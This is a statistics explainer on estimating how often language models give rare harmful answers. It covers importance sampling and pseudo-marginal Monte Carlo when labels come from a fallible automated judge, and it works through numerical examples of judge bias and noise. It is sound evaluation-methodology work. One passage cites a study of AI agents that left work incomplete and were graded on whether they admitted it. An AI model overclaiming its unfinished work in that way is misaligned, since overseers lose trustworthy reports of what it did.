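# Importance sampling with a noisy automated judge: estimating rare harmful-output rates

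## What is being estimated, and how a judge can be wrong

Importance sampling estimates properties of one probability distribution using random samples from another. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) describes its use in engineering, for example to estimate how often an earthquake will bring down a bridge that almost never fails. Engineers simulate conditions in which failure is common, then weight each simulated failure to account for how rarely those conditions occur in reality. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the technique to language models, which on some prompts give a harmful answer only once in ten thousand tries or less often. Such rates still matter at scale, because at one in ten thousand, a million requests produce about a hundred harmful answers.

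Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, unlike computing whether a simulated bridge has failed, and people read too slowly to label thousands of answers for every prompt. Evaluators therefore use an automated judge, usually another language model, which makes mistakes. Importance sampling weights those mistakes along with the correct labels, and how much they distort the estimate depends on what kind of mistakes they are.

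### The true rate and the judged rate

The target model is the language model being evaluated for harmful answers. Given a prompt, it produces the answer x with probability p(x). It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so p(x) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Anyone with access to those probabilities can compute p(x). When an evaluation covers many prompts, x stands for a prompt and its answer together.

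The true label Y(x) equals 1 if careful human experts would call the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. This makes expert opinion the standard, which is a convention, since experts disagree at the margin. The true rate θ is the probability that the target model's answer is harmful:

θ = Σ p(x) Y(x)

The sum runs over every possible answer; statistics texts usually write it as an integral.

The judge returns a verdict J, equal to 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. (Some judges return a score, and the evaluator picks a cut-off.) Asked once about the answer x, the judge flags it with probability m(x), the flagging probability. The judged rate is the probability that the judge calls the target model's answer harmful:

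θ_J = Σ p(x) m(x)

Published estimates are normally of θ_J. Angell and colleagues define their target as the probability that the judge classifies the output as harmful, and they list the fallibility of such judges as a limitation.

The two rates can differ widely. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the answers and the judge model fixed and changed only the wording of the judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six models' answers to 400 harmful requests under 12 wordings, all with the same definition of harm. The share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, one of the six models. At most one of these figures can be right, and without human labels, the experiment cannot show which wording came closest.

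### The price of brute-force sampling

Suppose for the moment that the true labels are available. The obvious way to measure θ is then brute-force sampling: draw N answers from the target model and count the harmful ones. The harmful share has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/N. Its relative error δ, the standard deviation divided by θ, is close to 1/√(Nθ) when θ is small. Beck and Zuev solve this for the number of draws:

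N ≈ 1/(θδ²)

With a true rate θ of 0.0001 and a relative error of 20%, the required number of draws N is 1/(0.0001 × 0.04), or 250,000. N has to be this large because the relative error depends on the expected number of harmful answers, Nθ, which is only about 25 here. The other answers add almost nothing to the estimate. Cutting the error to 10% takes a million draws.

Angell and colleagues studied 313 prompts. At 250,000 answers per prompt, that would mean generating and judging about 78 million answers. Their brute-force reference runs used 10,000 draws per prompt. At a true rate of 0.0001, a run of that size contains one harmful answer on average, and the resulting estimate has a relative error of about 100%.

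### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the answers from a different distribution, the proposal q(x), chosen to make harmful answers common. For language models the proposal can be a version of the target model that researchers have steered towards harm. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by q(x) in the definition of the true rate:

θ = Σ p(x) Y(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · Y(x)

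The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. The right-hand side is the average of w(x)Y(x) over answers from the proposal, which suggests drawing n answers x₁, …, xₙ from q and taking the mean of weight times label:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) Y(xᵢ)

If the proposal produces a particular harmful answer 5,000 times as often as the target model does, each appearance of that answer gets a weight of 1/5,000. Every weighted term has expected value θ, so their mean is an unbiased estimate of θ at any sample size.

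The algebra fails where q(x) is zero. If the proposal never produces a particular harmful answer, the estimate converges to a value below θ by that answer's contribution, and the gap can't be detected from the sample. The proposal must therefore give some probability to every harmful answer that the target model could produce. Even if q(x) is positive, when it is far smaller than p(x) the answer rarely appears in the sample and has an enormous weight when it does. Most runs then give estimates that are too low, and an occasional run gives one that is far too high. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce an estimate with infinite variance.

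Beck and Zuev derive the ideal proposal from the variance of the estimate, which is (E_q[w(x)²Y(x)] − θ²)/n. The variance falls to zero when q is the target model's own distribution restricted to harmful answers, q(x) = p(x)Y(x)/θ. Every draw is then harmful, every weight equals θ, and a single draw gives the exact rate. Nobody can use this proposal in practice, because writing it down requires θ, the unknown rate being estimated. A good proposal therefore produces harmful answers often and in roughly the same relative proportions as the target model.

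Practitioners often check the weights with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would carry as much information as the weighted sample. The usual formula is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dwarfs the rest. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, object that the formula ignores the quantity under estimation. Properly defined, effective sample size compares two variances for one particular estimate, so the same weighted sample can be excellent for one purpose and hopeless for another. Their rare-event example takes a proposal identical to the target. All weights equal 1 and the formula returns the full n, while the relative error of the estimated probability grows without limit as the event gets rarer. That is brute-force sampling, with a perfect score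 on the diagnostic and perhaps no harmful answer in the sample.

### Random and systematic error

So far the labels have been true. The gap between a single verdict and the true label splits into two parts:

J − Y(x) = [J − m(x)] + [m(x) − Y(x)]

The difference J − m(x) is random error. It varies between calls on the same answer and has mean zero, so repeated calls average it out. The difference m(x) − Y(x) is systematic error, which is the same on every call for a given answer.

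In a hypothetical case of random error, the judge passes an answer that explains how to write a phishing email, then flags the identical text a minute later. The error would be systematic if the judge flagged a harmless plot summary of a detective novel involving arsenic on each of a hundred calls. In that case m(x) is 1 and Y(x) is 0, and a hundred more calls would not correct the error.

Many mistakes are partly random and partly systematic. If the judge flags the harmful phishing answer nine times in ten, the average of many verdicts settles at 0.9, which is 0.1 below the correct value of 1. A majority vote over those verdicts would recover the right label, but it would give the wrong label for a harmful answer that the judge flags only four times in ten.

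A judge's verdicts can vary randomly even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judge models ten times on identical inputs at that setting. Verdicts flipped between runs at a rate of 0.13% for the steadiest judge and nearly 10% for the least steady. The judges were mostly picking the better of two answers, so these figures are only a loose guide to how consistently a judge would identify harm. For the study's main judge, the flips largely cancelled out in the totals. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* has figures for a stronger judge on a task closer to identifying harm.

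In that 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8 graded each of 774 runs eight times. In every run an AI agent had left its work incomplete, and the judge decided whether the agent had admitted it. All eight verdicts agreed on 705 runs (91.1%), and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. This agreement limits how large the random error can be, but it is not evidence against systematic error, because the judge could make the same mistake all eight times.

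In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured the correlation between errors in repeated calls to the same judge. On one benchmark it was 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. A correlation of 0.95 means that about 95% of the variation in the errors is between items, and repeated calls cannot reduce it. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

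Systematic errors may not cancel across answers, because misses can be more common than false alarms. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), the safety judge Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two other safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of the same 30, so switching to either would have fixed only about half of these misses. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives a variance formula for scores averaged over several judges. Adding data shrinks the noise terms, but the judge-bias term depends only on how many of the available judges are used. The formula sets the judges' average bias to zero, so it does not account for an error they all share.

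### Constant and input-dependent error

A judge's sensitivity r is the share of the target model's harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate f is the share of the model's harmless answers that it flags. Both are averages over answers. The judge's error is constant if every harmful answer has the same probability r of being flagged and every harmless answer has the same probability f. The error is input-dependent if either probability varies with the prompt or the answer.

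Suppose a fault in the grading software turns one in a thousand harmless verdicts into a flag, whatever the text. This error is constant because a lasagne recipe and an essay on tax law, both judged harmless, are equally likely to be flagged. The error would be input-dependent if the judge flagged instructions for forging a prescription when they were written in prose but passed the same instructions in verse.

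Real judges' error rates seem to depend on the input. In Zhang's experiment, rewording the judge's instructions moved the harmful rate by up to 39.6 percentage points on copyright requests but by only 3.5 on cybercrime requests, although the average harmful rates were similar (17.5% and 15.0%). *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested safety judges on 300 examples and on restyled versions of them, and found that small changes of style raised the false-negative rate (1 − r) by as much as 0.24. Values of r and f measured on one set of answers may therefore be wrong for another, and so may any correction that relies on them.

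### The judged-rate identity

Now put the judge's verdict in place of the true label. The answers still come from q, the judge gives one verdict Jᵢ on each, and the evaluator computes

θ̂_J = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) Jᵢ

Consider a single term. For a fixed answer x the weight is a constant and the expected verdict is m(x), so the term has expected value w(x)m(x). Averaging over answers from the proposal gives

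Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · m(x) = Σ p(x) m(x) = θ_J

The proposal cancels when we take the expectation, so by the law of large numbers the estimate converges to the judged rate as n grows, whatever the proposal. *Optimality in importance sampling* (LLorente and Martino, 2026) gives the more general result that when random noise affects the function being integrated, importance sampling converges to the integral of the function's mean.

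The result requires two conditions. First, the probability that the judge flags an answer must depend only on the answer, not on which distribution produced it. Second, the proposal must cover every answer the judge might flag, including harmless ones. A proposal that produced only harmful answers would miss all the false alarms, and its estimate would converge to rθ. This limit is often closer to the true rate θ than θ_J is, but building such a proposal would require a perfect judge.

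Random error has dropped out of the limit and affects only the spread of the estimate around it. Systematic error remains in full:

θ_J − θ = Σ p(x) [m(x) − Y(x)] = f(1 − θ) − (1 − r)θ

The last expression is false alarms minus misses. It also holds when the judge's error depends on the input, because r and f are averages over the target model's own answers. Better proposals and larger samples do not change this difference. Brute-force sampling is the case q = p and converges to the same θ_J, so agreement between the two methods checks the sampling but not the judge's accuracy.

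### The running example

Let the true rate be 0.0001, the sensitivity 0.9 and the false-positive rate 0.001. This judge gives the right verdict on 99.9% of the target model's answers. Its judged rate is

θ_J = 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.00109

which is eleven times the true rate. Harmless answers outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one, so a small false-positive rate swamps everything else, and roughly eleven in twelve flagged answers from the target model would be harmless. For misses and false alarms to cancel, f would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

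The proposal produces harmful answers half the time. It keeps the target model's relative probabilities among the harmful answers and among the harmless ones. Every harmful answer therefore has the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and every harmless answer has the weight 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. In real proposals, the weights vary from answer to answer.

With true labels, 10,000 draws from this proposal would estimate θ with a relative error of 1%. Brute-force sampling would need about 100 million draws to match that. The usual formula for effective sample size gives about 5,000, which illustrates the objection of Elvira and colleagues. In the example, however, the labels come from the judge, which gives one verdict per answer.

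| Answers | Share under the target model | Share under the proposal | Importance weight | Chance of a flag | Expected number in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.9 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.5 | about 2 | 0.001 | 5,000 |

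## The pseudo-marginal method: exact results from noisy evaluations

Importance sampling converges to the judged rate even though each verdict is partly random. A similar result holds for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that sample from a distribution by moving randomly among its possible values. When a distribution's density can't be computed but can be estimated by simulation, the algorithm can use the estimates in place of the density and still sample from exactly the right distribution, as long as the estimates are right on average and never negative. A judge's verdicts meet both conditions if the goal is to sample answers that the judge flags, but they can't meet both if the goal is to sample truly harmful answers and the judge ever flags a harmless one.

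### Family trees and population sizes

*Estimation of population growth or decline in genetically monitored populations* (Beaumont, 2003) used gene frequencies sampled at different times to infer how a population's size had changed. The probability of the observed frequencies, given the population's sizes at the oldest and newest samples, is a sum over every family tree that could connect the sampled genes, and there are far too many trees to list. Beaumont drew trees by importance sampling, which gives an unbiased estimate of the sum, and used these estimates to run a Markov chain over the population sizes.

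The result can be exact even when the inputs are noisy. Andrieu and Roberts (2009), in *The Pseudo-Marginal Approach for Efficient Monte Carlo Computations*, credit Beaumont with noticing this and extend the argument to a much wider class of estimates. They call the approach pseudo-marginal because the algorithm uses an estimate in place of a marginal density, which here is the density of the population sizes after summing over the trees.

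Physicists had the idea slightly earlier. Doucet, Pitt and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient implementation of Markov chain Monte Carlo*, trace it to Lin, Liu and Sloan's *A Noisy Monte Carlo Algorithm* (2000). Simulations of quarks involve a determinant that takes too long to compute exactly for large systems, so Lin and colleagues proposed replacing it with random estimates.

### The algorithm

The starting point is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Let h(x) be a function proportional to the wanted distribution. From its current state x, the chain draws a candidate x′ with probability k(x′|x) and computes the acceptance ratio

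a = h(x′) k(x|x′) / [h(x) k(x′|x)]

The chain moves to x′ with probability min(1, a). Otherwise it stays at x, which is counted again in the sample. When the chain spends time at each state in proportion to h, this rule makes the flow from x to x′ equal the flow back. Under mild conditions, the chain converges to those proportions. Textbooks also call k a proposal distribution, but k's candidates depend on the chain's current state, while the importance-sampling proposal q(x) generates each answer independently.

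Now suppose that h(x) is out of reach and the only thing available is a random estimate ĥ with mean h(x). The pseudo-marginal version keeps a pair in memory, the current state and the estimate that came with it. Murray and Graham (2016), in *Pseudo-Marginal Slice Sampling*, set out one step as follows:

1. Draw a candidate x′ from k(x′|x).
2. Draw one estimate ĥ′ at x′.
3. Compute the acceptance ratio with ĥ′ in place of h(x′) and the stored ĥ in place of h(x).
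4. With probability min(1, a), move to x′ and store ĥ′. Otherwise stay at x and keep the old ĥ.

The last instruction matters most, because drawing a new estimate at x after a failed move makes the method inexact.

To see why the stored version is exact, treat the pair (x, ĥ) as the state of an ordinary Metropolis–Hastings chain. Write g(ĥ|x) for the probability of getting the estimate ĥ at x, and let the target for pairs be ĥ·g(ĥ|x). The algorithm draws a candidate pair with probability k(x′|x)g(ĥ′|x′), so the acceptance ratio for pairs is

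[ĥ′ g(ĥ′|x′) · k(x|x′) g(ĥ|x)] / [ĥ g(ĥ|x) · k(x′|x) g(ĥ′|x′)] = ĥ′ k(x|x′) / [ĥ k(x′|x)]

Every g cancels, which is fortunate because nobody knows g. What remains is the ratio in step 3. The algorithm is therefore a correct sampler for pairs, with no approximation anywhere. The time it spends at x, whatever the estimate, comes from summing the target over ĥ:

Σ ĥ g(ĥ|x) = E[ĥ|x] = h(x)

The argument uses both conditions. The last equality requires the estimate to be unbiased, up to a constant factor common to all states, and ĥ·g(ĥ|x) can be a probability distribution, up to scale, only if ĥ is never negative. The argument does not depend on how noisy the estimate is. A chain that uses one family tree per estimate has the same limit as a chain that uses a thousand, although it may take much longer to get there. Andrieu and Roberts prove convergence for any number of draws per estimate, provided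 that the chain with exact values would converge and that every state has some chance of a failed move.

### Re-estimating the current state

The refreshed version of the algorithm, also called Monte Carlo within Metropolis or noisy Metropolis–Hastings, draws new estimates at both the current state and the candidate on every step. Medina-Aguayo, Lee and Roberts (2018) point out in *Stability of Noisy Metropolis-Hastings* that it predates the pseudo-marginal method. The refreshed version's long-run proportions are generally wrong, even though no single bad estimate can linger.

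A two-state example shows this. States A and B both have a true weight of 1, so a correct chain spends half its time at each. Estimates at B are always 1. Estimates at A are 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so their mean is also 1. The chain always proposes moving to the other state.

| Estimate at A | Chance of drawing it | Chance that a move from B to A succeeds | Chance that a move from A to B succeeds | Share of time in the pseudo-marginal chain |
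|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 37.5% |

The refreshed chain draws a new estimate for A at every attempt, so its success rates are the column averages, 3/4 for moves into A and 5/6 for moves out. In the long run, moves into and out of A must balance, so the share of time at A times 5/6 equals the share at B times 3/4. The chain therefore spends 9/19 of its time at A, or 47.4%. Although the estimates are unbiased, the noise does not average out, because min(1, a) limits the gain from a high estimate but not the loss from a low one.

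The pseudo-marginal chain keeps the estimate it used to enter A until it leaves. It enters A with the estimate 1.5 twice as often as with 0.5, and it stays for an average of 1.5 steps with the higher estimate and one step with the lower. The mean stay at A is therefore 4/3 steps, the same as at B, so the chain spends exactly 50% of its time at A.

Averaging several estimates at each evaluation brings the refreshed chain closer to the correct distribution. With two per evaluation, A's share rises to 48.8%. In some cases, though, a refreshed chain that averages too few estimates has no long-run proportions. Medina-Aguayo and colleagues give an example using a distribution on the positive integers in which each number is half as probable as the one before. The candidate is the next number up with probability 3/4 and the next number down otherwise. Each estimate takes one of two values, one six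 times the other, and has the correct mean. The pseudo-marginal chain converges quickly to the right distribution. In the refreshed chain, every number above 1 has a 25.4% chance of moving up and a 25.0% chance of moving down, so the chain drifts towards infinity, even though the number 1 has half the true probability. Averaging enough estimates per evaluation fixes this problem too.

### Sticking

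The exact method can get stuck at a state whose density it has overestimated. Suppose the stored estimate for the current state is 50 times too high, while the neighbouring states have the same true density and accurate estimates. Each attempted move then succeeds with probability 1/50, so the chain repeats the current state for about 50 steps. Over an infinite run this does no harm, because such overestimates are rare in just the right proportion, but a run of practical length may contain one such stretch too many, or none.

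Medina-Aguayo and colleagues measured the effect on a time-series model simple enough for an exact calculation. With 250 simulated paths per estimate, the pseudo-marginal chain accepted 10.4% of its moves. The chain with exact densities accepted 25.6%. The refreshed chain accepted 28.3%, but it converged to a slightly wrong answer.

As a partial remedy, Murray and Graham treat the random numbers behind the estimate as part of the state. Their algorithm alternates between changing those numbers with x fixed and changing x with the numbers fixed, so that x moves over a surface without noise. On a five-dimensional test problem, this gave a smoother picture of the distribution for the same computing effort. The method requires control over the random numbers, which users of a language-model judge may not have, given that verdicts from Ayyagari's judges changed between identical calls even at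 temperature zero.

Doucet and colleagues recommend running enough simulation per estimate to bring the standard deviation of its logarithm to about 1.2, or between 1.0 and 1.7 depending on the circumstances. This tolerance is generous, since at 1.2 an estimate one standard deviation too high is more than three times the true value. The calculation assumes that the noise is the same at every state. *Large Sample Asymptotics of the Pseudo-Marginal Method* (Schmon, Deligiannidis and colleagues, 2019) justifies this assumption for large data sets, where the plausible parameter values lie in a small region and the noise hardly varies within it. No comparable justification holds for a judge, because its consistency can change from one answer to the next. The recommendation also depends on the logarithm of the estimate, which is undefined for a verdict of 0.

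### From densities to verdicts

In the genetics problem the density is noisy, whereas with a judge the density p(x) is exact and the verdict J is noisy. The argument still applies if we take h(x) to be p(x)m(x), the probability that the target model gives the answer x and the judge then flags it. One call to the judge gives the estimate p(x)J, which is never negative and has mean p(x)m(x), so both conditions hold.

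The chain starts from an answer that the judge has flagged and calls the judge once for each candidate. If the judge does not flag the candidate, the estimate is zero and the chain rejects the move. If the judge flags it, the verdicts cancel in the acceptance ratio, which then depends only on the probabilities of the two answers. When the judge flags an answer nine times in ten, the chain moves to that answer nine tenths as often as it would if the judge always flagged it, and stays there just as long. The chain therefore spends time on each answer in proportion to p(x)m(x), as the theory requires.

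The refreshed version fails here because it judges the current answer again at every step, and whenever the judge passes both the current and proposed answers, the acceptance ratio is zero divided by zero. Medina-Aguayo and colleagues restrict their analysis to strictly positive estimates for this reason.

The chain could get stuck for a very long time. Suppose a stock refusal makes up a tenth of the target model's answers, and the judge flags it once in 100,000 calls. If the chain reached it on one of those calls, it would store a probability of 0.1. The other flagged answers might each have a probability around one in a billion, because any particular long text is very improbable. With k symmetric, an attempt to leave would succeed about once in a hundred million times.

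The chain therefore samples the target model's answers given that the judge flags them, so the method is exact for the judged event. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2021) state the general rule in *A survey of Monte Carlo methods for noisy and costly densities*. The pseudo-marginal chain, like importance sampling, converges to expectations under the mean of the noisy evaluations, even if that mean is not the density the user intended. A harmless answer that the judge flags on every call keeps its full weight p(x), and in the running example most of the chain's output would be harmless.

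### The missing constant

Even for the judged event, the chain does not estimate θ_J, the failure probability that the evaluator wants. Metropolis–Hastings uses only ratios of h, so the normalising constant, which is the sum of h over all states, cancels. This makes the algorithm useful in genetics, where the constant is unknown and of little interest. But when h(x) = p(x)m(x), the constant is Σ p(x)m(x), which is θ_J. If a second judge flagged every answer half as often as the first, the judged rate would be half as large, but the chain's long-run proportions would be the same.

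One could instead run a chain that ignores the judge's verdicts as it moves over the target model's answers, then count the answers the judge flags. This gives the judged rate, but it amounts to brute-force sampling with correlated draws.

Importance sampling gives the constant directly, since its estimate θ̂_J converges to θ_J. A pseudo-marginal chain could still show what flagged answers look like or help design a proposal.

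### The corrected verdict

Exactness for true harm would require an unbiased evaluation of p(x)Y(x). Suppose that the judge's error rates depend on known features of an answer, such as its topic and length. Write r(x) for the probability that the judge flags a harmful answer with the features of x, and f(x) for the probability that it flags a harmless one. The flagging probability is then

m(x) = f(x) + [r(x) − f(x)] Y(x)

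Solving for Y(x) and putting the single verdict J in place of m(x) gives the corrected verdict:

C = (J − f(x)) / (r(x) − f(x))

For a given answer, the mean of C is exactly Y(x), provided that r(x) and f(x) are known and differ. In practice, they have to be estimated from human labels. If r(x) and f(x) are close, the judge can barely distinguish harmful from harmless answers of that kind, and C takes very large values.

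With the running example's constant rates of 0.9 and 0.001, a flag becomes 0.999/0.899, or about 1.111, and a pass becomes −0.001/0.899, or about −0.0011. These values average 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Passes on harmless answers are so common that their small negative values together cancel the false alarms.

Importance sampling can use negative terms because it only takes an average. Among 10,000 draws from the proposal, the 5,000 harmful answers contribute about 1.0 to the weighted sum. The 5,000 harmless answers have weights of about 2. Five false alarms among them add about 11.1, and the other 4,995 answers subtract about 11.1. Dividing the remaining 1.0 by 10,000 gives 0.0001, the true rate. These are expected numbers, and a single run can differ greatly from them. With four false alarms instead of five, the estimate is −0.00012, which is impossible for a rate,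 but the average over many runs is correct only if such estimates are included.

The pseudo-marginal chain cannot use the corrected verdict, because the evaluation p(x)C is negative whenever J = 0 and f(x) is positive, and the target for pairs is then no longer a probability distribution. Setting negative values to zero does not help. In the running example, a pass would then count 0 and a flag 1.111, which is the original verdict times a constant, so the chain would again sample the judged event. Such clipping can distort other distributions too. In one experiment, Llorente and colleagues added symmetric noise to a density and replaced negative results with zero, which raised the variance of one coordinate from 1.38 to 6.74.

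Lin and colleagues keep negative estimates by using the absolute value of the estimate in the chain and moving its sign into the quantity being averaged. To find the mean of some quantity O, they divide the average of O times the sign by the average of the sign. They tested this on a model with five states whose exact average energy is 0.180086. In the noisiest test, 44% of the estimates were negative, and a million samples still gave 0.1794, with a standard error of 0.0017. That error is about twelve times as large as with almost no noise, because positive and negative terms nearly cancel. *The Kentucky Noisy Monte Carlo Algorithm for Wilson Dynamical Fermions* uses the same method, but on the assumption that negative values will be very rare. With the corrected verdict in the running example, about 48% of the chain's samples would have a negative sign. The method would remain valid in principle,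 but it would need many more samples and would still not give the normalising constant.

A different formula cannot avoid the negative values. For a harmless answer, the correct evaluation p(x)Y(x) is zero, and a random quantity that is never negative can have mean zero only if it is always zero. An unbiased, non-negative evaluation must therefore give zero for every harmless answer on every call, which is possible from verdicts alone only if the judge never flags a harmless answer. In that case f(x) is zero, the corrected verdict reduces to J/r(x), and the pseudo-marginal chain would sample the truly harmful answers.

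## Importance sampling when each verdict is partly chance

Random error in the verdicts makes an importance sampling estimate from a limited number of draws less precise, but it does not change the judged rate θ_J to which the estimate converges. If the judge occasionally flags harmless answers by chance, importance sampling can even be less accurate than brute-force sampling.

### The variance that noise adds

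*Optimality in Noisy Importance Sampling* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2022) analyses the case where every evaluation of a function is a random draw instead of an exact value. The noisy evaluation at x has mean μ(x) and variance s(x)². (The paper uses m(x) for the mean, but here m(x) is the flagging probability.) The estimate is the average of the noisy evaluations, each divided by q(x).

Its variance follows from the law of total variance, which adds the average variance within groups to the variance between the groups' means. A group here consists of all the evaluations one might get at the same x. The result is

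Var = (1/n) E_q[s(x)²/q(x)²] + (the variance with exact evaluations of μ)

The noise adds the first term. Both terms shrink in proportion to 1/n, so noise does not slow the rate of convergence, but it can make the variance much larger at any given n.

With a yes/no judge, the noisy evaluation is p(x)J, which has mean p(x)m(x) and variance p(x)²m(x)[1 − m(x)]. Substituting these gives

Var(θ̂_J) = (1/n) { E_q[w(x)² m(x)(1 − m(x))] + Var_q[w(x)m(x)] }

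For a given weight, the noise is greatest when the judge is equally likely to flag the answer or pass it. The weight usually matters more than the flagging probability, because the noise variance is proportional to the square of the weight. An answer with weight 2 and a flagging probability of 0.001 adds about 400,000 times as much noise variance as an answer with weight 0.0002 and a flagging probability of 0.5.

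The two terms also combine into a simpler expression. Since J is 0 or 1, J² equals J, and the variance is

Var(θ̂_J) = (1/n) [Σ p(x)²m(x)/q(x) − θ_J²]

### The best proposal for a noisy judge

Llorente and colleagues show that the variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to √(μ(x)² + s(x)²). The best proposal therefore favours regions where the noise s(x) is large as well as regions where the function μ(x) is large. In one of their experiments, the function is flat between 0.1 and 10, while the noise is zero at 1 and grows towards both ends of the range. The best proposal would be flat if evaluations were exact, but with strong noise it puts very little probability near 1.

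For the judge, μ² + s² is p²m² + p²m(1 − m), which is p²m. The best proposal is therefore proportional to p(x)√m(x). This can also be proved directly from the simpler variance expression, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

(Σ p√m)² = (Σ [p√m/√q]·√q)² ≤ (Σ p²m/q)(Σ q) = Σ p²m/q

The two sides are equal only when q is proportional to p√m.

Someone who ignored the noise would choose q proportional to p(x)m(x), the distribution that the pseudo-marginal chain samples. If the judge has some chance of flagging every answer, this choice makes Σ p²m/q equal to θ_J and the variance θ_J(1 − θ_J)/n, the same as for brute-force sampling. This proposal draws rarely flagged answers too seldom, so they have large weights when the judge does flag them. With q proportional to p(x)√m(x), an answer that the judge flags once in 10,000 calls is drawn a hundredth as often as an equally probable answer that it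 always flags, instead of a ten-thousandth as often.

Llorente and colleagues give a yes/no example, but their formula for the best proposal is wrong. In the example, each evaluation is either zero or the density's maximum p_max, with probabilities that make its mean p(x). They give the optimum as p(x)√(1 + [p_max − p(x)]²). Their general result makes the best proposal proportional to √(μ² + s²). Here μ² + s² = p² + p(p_max − p) = p·p_max, so the best proposal is proportional to √p(x). The later survey by Llorente and Martino restates the general result without the example.

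With exact evaluations of a function that is never negative, the ideal proposal has zero variance. With a noisy judge the minimum is

[(Σ p(x)√m(x))² − θ_J²]/n

The square root of m exceeds m whenever m is strictly between 0 and 1, so the minimum is zero only if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Otherwise, verdicts still depend partly on chance, however well the evaluator chooses the answers.

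### Five false positives

In the running example, suppose that all the judge's errors are random. On each call, it flags any harmless answer with probability 0.001 and any harmful answer with probability 0.9. Among 10,000 draws from the proposal, the judge flags about 4,500 harmful answers with a weight of 0.0002 each, which add 0.9 to the weighted sum. It also flags about five harmless answers with a weight of about 2 each, which add 10. The five false positives, out of about 4,505 flags, therefore make up 92% of the estimate.

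The number of false positives varies from run to run. With three, the estimate is 0.00069, and with seven it is 0.00149. The relative error of the judged rate is 41%, compared with 1% with true labels. Brute-force sampling has a lower relative error, 30%, because 10,000 answers from the target model contain about 10.9 flagged ones.

| Proposal | Harmful share of the draws | Relative error of the judged rate, 10,000 draws |
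|---|---|---|
| Running example | 50% | 41% |
| Proportional to p(x)m(x) | 8.3% | 30% |
| Target model itself (brute force) | 0.01% | 30% |
| Proportional to p(x)√m(x), the optimum | 0.3% | 29% |

Even the optimal sampling distribution reduces the variance by only about 8% compared with brute force. Importance sampling works by making a rare event common, which is possible only if the event is concentrated in certain answers. These false positives are spread evenly over the harmless answers, so no choice of answers makes them much more frequent.

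A more aggressive proposal makes the estimate less reliable while appearing to improve it. If 99% of the draws were harmful, only 100 of the 10,000 would be harmless, each with a weight of about 100. Nine runs in ten would then contain no false positive and return about 0.00009, close to the true rate. The other one would return about 0.01, a hundred times the true rate. An evaluator who ran it once would probably see a stable-looking estimate and have no reason to doubt it.

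The usual effective sample size is about 5,000, which does not reflect the 41% error. The effective sample size computed from the weights of the flagged answers alone is about 6, which matches that error (1/√6 ≈ 0.41). This version can still be misleading when a run happens to contain no false positives.

Knowing the false-positive rate does not solve the problem either, because the corrected verdict C removes the bias but not the noise. To estimate the true rate θ with a relative error of 10%, an evaluator using C would need about 25 million draws from the proposal, or 13 million from the target model. With true labels, 100 draws from the proposal would be enough.

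The 41% would be the same if the false positives were systematic, for example if the judge always flagged the same one in a thousand harmless answers. A single run would look no different. But a proposal could reduce the variance by sampling those answers more often, although the estimate would still converge to 0.00109. Random false positives can fall on any harmless answer, so a proposal can't target them, but calling the judge again can remove them.

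### Averages and majority votes

Suppose the evaluator calls the judge R times on every answer and replaces the verdict with the share of calls that flagged the answer. If the calls are independent for a given answer, the share still has mean m(x), and the noise variance falls to m(x)[1 − m(x)]/R. Noise accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance in the running example, so ten calls per answer reduce the relative error from 41% to 13%. The estimate still converges to 0.00109.

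A majority vote changes the limit itself. With three independent calls, a harmless answer gets a majority of flags with probability

3f²(1 − f) + f³ ≈ 0.000003

The sensitivity rises from 0.9 to 0.972 by the same formula. The judged rate becomes 0.0001002, almost exactly the true rate, partly because the remaining misses and false alarms happen to cancel.

| Calls per answer | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Judged rate by majority vote | Relative error, 10,000 answers |
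|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00109 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.000003 | 0.000100 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.00000001 | 0.000099 | 1.7% |

The 24% spread for three calls combines very unequal runs. About 66 runs in 67 contain no false positive and give estimates of roughly 0.000097, with a spread of 1%. In the remaining run, the judge labels one harmless answer harmful in at least two of the three calls, which triples the estimate.

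Majority voting over three verdicts can stop once two agree, so 10,000 answers take about 21,000 judge calls instead of 30,000. Another rule calls the judge a second time only on flagged answers and counts an answer as harmful if both calls flag it. This takes about 14,500 calls and lowers the false-positive rate to one in a million, but it also lowers the sensitivity to 0.81.

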